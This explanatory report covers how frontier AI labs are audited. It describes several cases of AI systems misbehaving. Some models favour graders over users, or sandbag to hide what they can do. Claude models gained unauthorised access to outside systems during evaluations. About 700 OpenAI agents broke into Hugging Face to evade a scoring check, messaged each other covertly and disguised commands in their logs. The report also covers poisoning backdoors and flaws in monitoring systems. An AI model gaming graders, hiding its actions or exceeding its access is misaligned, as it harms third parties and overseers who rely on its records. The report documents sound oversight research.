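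| Checkpoint | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint.

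A broader test ran four checkpoints on 14 coding evaluations, using trivial style choices such as single or double quotation marks. As RL went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, behaviour changed much less between checkpoints, which suggests that RL had specifically altered how the models responded to graders. However, on two of the four main tasks, the shift towards the grader was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

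Højmark and colleagues had first tried the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but it found that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 checkpoints also came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the product customers used.

Safety training might not remove the tendency, though. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI worked together on training models not to scheme. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. One possible reason, according to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, is that the training changes what a model has learned about graders and oversight without changing its values.

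A lab has less reason to act on reward-seeking than on open cheating, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well as a model that shares its developers' aims. The problem may escape both customers and the lab's own tests until the model does work that is graded badly or not at all.

### Poisoned training data

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied attacks that plant documents in a model's training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

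Souly and colleagues found that roughly the same small number of documents could poison models of every size they tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

An auditor who examines only the finished model and doesn't know the trigger sees a normal model, and IAPS notes that poisoned examples may leave no obvious traces in it. Reading random samples of the training data also becomes less useful as the dataset grows, because the same few poisoned documents are mixed in with many more clean ones.

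The result may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger, or for more complicated behaviours. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a different poison, which made models favour one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model but under 15% in the two largest, which had up to 1.3 billion parameters.

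None of these experiments measured what a poisoned model would cost its maker, though gibberish would soon bring complaints from customers.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a fault of this general kind. The Anthropic researchers invented 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which score answers during training, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing the errors and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide its reasons.

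Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could search a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth had no access to the data. The teams' access to the model also varied. After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers gave each one of the 52 odd behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with access to training data succeeded.

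Questioning the model did produce clues. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, answered that chocolate added depth of flavour. It also rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors used sparse autoencoders, tools that pick out concepts in a network's internal activity, and found links between the odd behaviours and training documents about reward models. The decisive step was finding the few documents that described the errors. Teams could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it could produce on the subject.

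The game probably overstates the value of training data. Only four teams took part, and the fault came from a small batch of readable documents, which Marks and colleagues don't expect to be typical of real faults. The training method also made the model unusually likely to reveal information about the invented errors, which it did in 2.4% of its outputs when given an empty prompt. Marks expects this rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of pre-training.

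A fault that arises during RL may not be explained in any document, so an auditor would have to work it out from the grader's code and the rollouts, which is slower than reading a list.

### Automated auditors

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 test models for it to investigate. They trained four versions of the main test model for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, faking solutions to impossible coding problems and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

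The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
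| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many automatically written prompts that had the model play the user | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools for reading or altering internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the harder models they helped little or made results worse.

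Even the best rate, 58%, is less impressive than it sounds because it allows ten guesses. In a real audit, a report with one true finding and nine false suspicions would waste a lot of the lab's time.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. That difference could decide whether an audit is worth paying for. If a lab with $500 million at stake would pay $15 million for a check that finds half of all faults, it might well refuse to pay the same for one that finds a fifth.

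Agents sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. In the models that faked solutions to coding problems, one tool for reading internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for the specific trick. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that automated auditors can be sensitive to the context they receive, so a lab that writes the briefing may unintentionally influence the result.

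None of AuditBench's tools let the agent search training data, so the benchmark can't show whether such access would have helped the agent as much as it helped the human teams.

### What earlier checkpoints reveal

An auditor who has only the finished model must guess which subjects to ask about, but one who also has a checkpoint from before the suspect training can look for what changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by comparing how strongly two versions of a model favour each possible next word. In its test on the hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, each of which matched one of the invented errors. With Spanish text, words for colours stood out, which matched another.

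A list like this gives the auditor reason to ask about recipes, though it doesn't explain a fault. Earlier checkpoints can also show roughly when a fault appeared. The o3 study found that sensitivity to the grader grew during RL, and Qi and colleagues found no unauthorised attacks before the training on hackable environments. In both cases an auditor would know which stretch of training to inspect. With only the late checkpoint, the auditor could measure the behaviour but would have much less idea where it came from.

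Comparing a model with other models may partly substitute for checkpoints that a lab won't share. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) looks for internal features of a model that a reference set of models can't account for. The method ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. However, the objectives were small and peculiar, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and the researchers used prompts on which the models displayed them, an advantage real auditors wouldn't have.

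### Letting auditors train the model

Answering some questions requires permission to change a model as well as to read its records. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) looked at models that conceal what they can do, which could lead a lab to underestimate a dangerous model. The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic collaborated on the study. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team of three or four people, who didn't know how the first had trained the models, had to identify the underperforming ones.

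In the first phase, the investigators had up to 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging the other three models. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, which is still slightly worse than coin tosses would do on average.

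Training on a single correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that had not been underperforming deliberately, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. This kind of training may be good enough for a lab that only wants to measure a dangerous ability accurately, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a short-term precaution. An auditor who has to report whether a model was underperforming deliberately needs better evidence.

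The study had one team of investigators and ten models, including those from a practice game, which is too few to give a reliable detection rate. It does show that 240 person-hours of skilled work can produce mostly wrong answers.

### Faults nobody planted

Planted faults are convenient because researchers know the right answer, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model. A fault that emerges gradually from many training environments may be more diffuse. Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that accidental underperformance might be easier to detect than the kind their first team built to fool the investigators.

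Anthropic's 2026 assessment has since provided a test with naturally occurring faults. It examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they had no access. The company concluded that some of the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

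Anthropic then searched its own models and training data back to the Claude 4 series, with more access than any outside auditor is likely to get. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most worrying incident. The behaviour appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to improve alignment reduced the behaviour but didn't show what had caused it.

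Qi and colleagues tentatively consider reward hacking a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their experiment shows that training on hackable environments can produce similar attacks, but not that such training caused these incidents. In the auditing game, teams had the whole answer once they found the right documents, but Anthropic had all of its own records and still couldn't trace the fault to one source.

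The investigation also provides some evidence that an outside check can help even before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, the company discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

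### What the labs chose to study

No law required any of these experiments. The poisoning, reward-seeking and sandbagging studies were voluntary collaborations between labs and outside organisations, while Anthropic ran the auditing game and both reward-hacking experiments itself. Anthropic staff, participants in its fellowship programme and outside researchers worked together on AuditBench.

The collaborations gave limited access to the labs' commercial training. Souly and colleagues trained their own models, so their study didn't examine the data behind a commercial one. Taylor and colleagues built their underperforming models from Llama, Meta's openly available model. Only the Apollo and OpenAI study used checkpoints from a commercial model's training. OpenAI had released that model, o3, more than a year before the study appeared, so the access doesn't show whether a lab would open its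 latest training run to the same scrutiny.

Published studies also can't show which proposals a lab turned down or which results it withheld. Although labs have published some bad news, such as Anthropic's account of its failed pre-release audits, the choice of subjects still matters. AuditBench included a secret loyalty that its researchers had planted in an open model, but none of these studies searched a commercial model for a loyalty that someone might really have put there.

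## Reviews and test arrangements up to August 2026

Researchers controlled the conditions of the auditing games and decided which faults to plant. When labs let outsiders examine their real systems, the labs usually decided what the evaluators would see, and nobody knew in advance which faults, if any, the systems had.

### Early tests that METR refused to call audits

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. While part of ARC, the team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the versions tested. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements affected some of the weaknesses that had limited the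 earlier versions, so the tests were poor evidence about the released model.

Some people took METR for an auditor, but METR replied in an Alignment Forum post that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work, so METR was neither entitled nor obliged to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. The labs also hadn't formally agreed to consider the results when deciding on a release. METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but didn't yet have any.

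Access to finished models has improved a lot since then. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, along with a version without the usual guardrails and the model's unedited chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR had begun asking for written assurances the year before, during its evaluation of GPT-5, because testing can't easily establish some facts, such as whether a lab has trained a model to hide an ability. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results weren't misleading.

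### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In August 2025 the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 put up little resistance when simulated users asked for help with terrorist attacks, biological weapons and drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed complex instructions well but were more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether they made things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

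A competitor has the skill to run such tests but also a motive to make the other company look bad. Anthropic does not seem to have acted on that motive, since it reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models. It also acknowledged that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools.

The labs gave up little in the exchange. All six models were already on the market, so an outsider with an ordinary account could have run many of the same tests. Neither lab had to show the other its training data or graders, and two competitors would be unlikely to agree to that. The exchange could therefore show that GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests, but not what in its training had made it so compliant.

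### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR got closer to the training itself at Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, the company drafted a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, corrupt the training data of its successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for duties that the company's scaling policy might later impose. It concludes that the risk from Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. An internal team and METR both reviewed the report.

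METR began its review on 20 August and published it on 28 October as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR its internal team's review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. Anthropic also let METR compare notes with Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.

A question from METR led Anthropic to find a possible training problem it had missed. Developers and automated monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave out that reasoning without changing its behaviour, which makes monitoring less useful. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not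 have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information on how it had dealt with the issue in three of its models.

Anthropic carried out the investigation itself, though, and METR saw only what the company reported back. METR tried to check some of Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview adds only a little evidence. METR acknowledged afterwards that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

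Anthropic's report improved during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it thought a model could learn not to put misaligned aims into words. It also gave little weight to Anthropic's success in auditing games as evidence that the company would catch subtle misalignment, because the behaviours planted in those games were broad and easy to trigger.

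The second review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, was much quicker. Anthropic sent a draft on 11 February 2026, METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, and Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it admitted in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

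This time METR asked about the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic had run an automated scan to estimate whether those tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those, which substantially reduced METR's concern. METR also recommended that the scanning prompt ask more explicitly about the incentives that the scoring function creates. METR was judging Anthropic's account of the scan and did not inspect the tasks and graders itself.

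METR also criticized a survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had mainly relied on to argue that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. According to the sabotage report, none of the 16 participants believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally thought this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up with them. It worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Anthropic had published the original answers in the model's system card, so any careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy.

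METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report. The revisions mostly dealt with gaps in the argument. For example, METR had objected that the report treated reinforcement learning as the main source of misalignment, although pre-training and supervised fine-tuning could cause it too. METR's practical recommendations were harder to satisfy, such as monitoring close to 100% of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of about 10%.

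When METR (2026) published the review on 12 March, Anthropic had not yet updated the public version of its own report. METR said it expected the update to match what it had seen and promised a further review if any differences affected its opinions. In May METR (2026) published another review, of Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating research, and again Anthropic had not yet updated the public version of the report. For a while, readers of both reviews had to rely on METR's account of the revised text.

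### The Frontier Risk Report

By late 2025, METR (2025) planned to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. Labs use their best models internally before the public sees them, so a risk can arise well before any release. Assessing at regular intervals also avoids delaying releases.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and, in May, published a report covering all four.

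The public report covered "rogue deployments", which METR defines as sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very robust against security measures. It expected this to change substantially within months. The report also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

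Some of the evidence came from an exercise at Anthropic, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of the company's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, *Updates*, 2026). An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise independently of the four-company assessment.

In its report, METR avoided inviting safety comparisons between the four companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its argument. These omissions are understandable in a pilot that needed everyone's cooperation. However, customers and legislators could not use the report to find out which company had the weakest safeguards, so it gave that company little reason to catch up.

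### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed the incident from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and was on contract to METR.

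The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to carry out the attack. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the scoring program. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared system.

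About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked. They already knew how to produce answers that the program would mark as correct, but they believed it would also check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They wanted to get around this check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

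The behaviour resembles reward hacking, but OpenAI was testing these agents rather than training them, so they had presumably learned earlier to chase a score.

#### Access and missing records

The investigators first agreed to two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they questioned how OpenAI had assembled this collection, the company invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. They published their report on 26 August.

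Wijk and colleagues checked how much was still missing from their collection by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could use the same method to check a lab's disclosure against a second set of records. It works only if the lab hands over both sets and no one has altered them.

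In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had disguised their actions so that the record showed one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, fairly obvious trials of this, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. This adds to an auditor's usual worry that a lab will withhold or edit its logs, because even a completely honest lab could hand over a false record.

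#### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of the model, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. Over the three visits, OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute tenfold.

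The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made some serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and in one case they did not clearly state that an agent had acted deceptively. The human investigators checked what they could, but often had to rely on the AI agents' conclusions.

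GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A second model from another company would have been a useful cross-check, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

#### What the investigation left out

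OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The investigators couldn't follow several leads about training. OpenAI had said in a public talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. One of its researchers mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they helped one another so readily. Both subjects were out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained and used the model behind most of the attack, citing intellectual property. The investigators no longer had access to that model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

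It is debatable whether the investigation was independent, because OpenAI supplied the data and the main analytical tool, set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that concern about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The report's main findings are embarrassing to OpenAI, so the company clearly didn't dictate them. The restrictions on scope are more worrying, because they can prevent damaging findings without the lab having to censor anything. They excluded the origins of the behaviour and the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem.

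### Testing OpenAI's monitoring from inside

While that investigation was going on, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI on a separate assignment. From 21 July to 11 August, the two tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring.

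They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, so even a flawless system would have missed 6% to 25% of it. The estimate describes the system at the start of the exercise, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. According to CNA, AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Attackers could also steal secrets from the evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information.

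OpenAI received a 61-page report, and in October the public got a broad summary. The company told the evaluators that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this. Verification would probably have required another visit, because the flaws were in internal systems that outsiders can't normally reach.

The exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic fit the theory that labs volunteer when a hidden fault would hurt them, since unmonitored agents could damage a lab's own systems or leak its secrets. The exercises don't show that a lab would welcome evaluators as readily if they were looking for a fault that harms only outsiders.

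### Government institutes

Governments have run voluntary tests of their own. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Biden administration had set up the institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the cooperation continued. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of joint work on the risks its models pose in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

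In July 2025 CAISI also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI gave CAISI's experts early access to learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities, which they at first thought harmless because of other protections. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Evaluators with only a few days might well have concluded that the flaws were harmless.

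This account comes from OpenAI, which published it to show that voluntary cooperation works. The company would have been less likely to include a test that found nothing or ended in an argument.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading labs supported government testing of models before release, but the following spring several still hadn't given the UK's AI Security Institute that access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its US counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The UK institute has since worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse.

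A US executive order of 2 June 2026 kept government testing voluntary. It provides for 30 days of access to a model but creates no licensing system, so a lab that refuses access can still release its model. If these are calendar days, they include about 21 working days. That could give evaluators enough time at labs that cooperate, since several evaluators consider 20 working days necessary for a proper test.

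### Control over publication

Evaluators generally gained access to more material between 2023 and 2026, but their freedom to publish did not grow steadily alongside it.

| Arrangement | The lab's control over publication | What evaluators could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic review, October 2025 | Anthropic checked the text before publication | METR reported that Anthropic changed nothing |
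| Anthropic review, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact details or veto the whole review | METR reported that it reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could redact or anonymise their own information, but not veto the final report | METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post | METR disclosed that it needed this approval |
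| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | The investigators stated whether important redactions remained unexplained |
| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI, published October 2026 | OpenAI limited publication to a broad summary and could redact it | The evaluators could not disclose redactions independently |

The Frontier Risk Report was the least subject to a company veto, but a month later METR again needed OpenAI's approval for a post about a single model. The monitoring exercise combined unusually deep access with some of the tightest limits on publication. Deeper access may bring tighter limits, since a careless sentence can do a lab more harm when the evaluator has read its source code. Even so, letting evaluators disclose that they had removed something would do a lab very little harm. METR and Redwood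 said they expected more transparency in future.

A lab can sometimes hide bad results more effectively by leaving a review quietly than by vetoing it. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review in March 2026, but it had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing appeared. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could have left silently at any time before they approved the use of their private information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing bad results, the public could not have known.

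METR can examine a lab's internal models and monitoring systems only if the lab lets it in, and more donations won't change that. Lack of money is probably not its main weakness in these negotiations, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

### Would the labs have found the problems anyway?

Evaluators found real faults during these exercises, but it is hard to tell how many the labs would have found on their own. No one has compared similar labs with and without outside evaluators. There are only a few frontier labs, they differ in many ways, and they decide for themselves whether to take part.

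The strongest evidence that an outsider made a difference comes from the 2025 sabotage review. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on its models' reasoning was negligible, and changed its mind only after METR asked for details. Without that request, it would probably have kept its original view. The evidence is weaker for the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, because the company was already working on the system and might have found the same flaws itself. OpenAI conducted its own investigation after the Hugging Face attack, so the outsiders may have contributed mainly by making the findings more credible and more public.

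A lab could measure this more directly by having its own team search the same system at the same time, with neither group seeing the other's results until both had finished. The number of serious faults that only the outsiders found would fairly estimate what they added. Anthropic came fairly close to this arrangement in 2025, when its internal team and METR both reviewed the sabotage report, but METR received a draft of the internal review near the start of its work.

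Volunteers' results may also be a poor guide to what would happen if a law brought in all the other labs. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful labs have two hidden faults each and repair 90% of those that an evaluator reports, while careless labs have six and repair only 30%. If evaluators find half of all faults, they will report one at each careful lab and three at each careless one, and both kinds of lab will make an average of 0.9 repairs. If only careful labs volunteer, their record will make faults look rarer across all labs than they are, and make labs look more willing to fix them.

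As far as the published accounts show, none of these exercises let outsiders inspect the graders and rollouts of a training run in progress. METR came closest, by asking about Anthropic's training, while the Hugging Face investigators had to leave training out of their investigation. If the labs keep their promises of employee-level access in September 2026, outsiders could make such an inspection.

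## Evaluators working inside the labs since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei made the proposal in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports that he wanted every frontier developer to give these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that a lab keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models are aligned. The promises came at a time when details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public.

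"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because two employees of the same lab may see very different things. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained what the company meant. Embedded evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. Among the contracts that followed, METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to that description, while OpenAI's terms fall well short.

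### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. The announcement contained few firm terms, and Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the deal allows Accenture to work for other developers and Anthropic to bring in other evaluators.

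Publication was harder to agree on. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. A second Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said that, to judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need information the company regards as crucial intellectual property. A grader's scoring rule, for example, might be both commercially valuable and the cause of a fault in the model.

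METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It wanted labs to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced METR's terms the next day. The two sides must have been negotiating for some time, so the published proposals can't have influenced the deal much, though METR had presumably made the same requests in private.

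Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the nonprofit that evaluates biological capabilities, has these terms for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
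- At the top tier, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the middle tier. METR has these terms.

SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the current review. That would be a sensible way to build trust, but an evaluator hoping for broader rights also has a reason not to annoy the company that grants them.

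METR's six-person team has roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR's reviewers had much less contact with staff in 2025, completing only one interview before publishing their review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

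Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding these details could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, since that would weaken any monitor that reads the chain of thought.

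The team works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it presumably makes it harder for the team to ask those colleagues to check a doubtful analysis.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer. The company admits the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

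### OpenAI's four agreements

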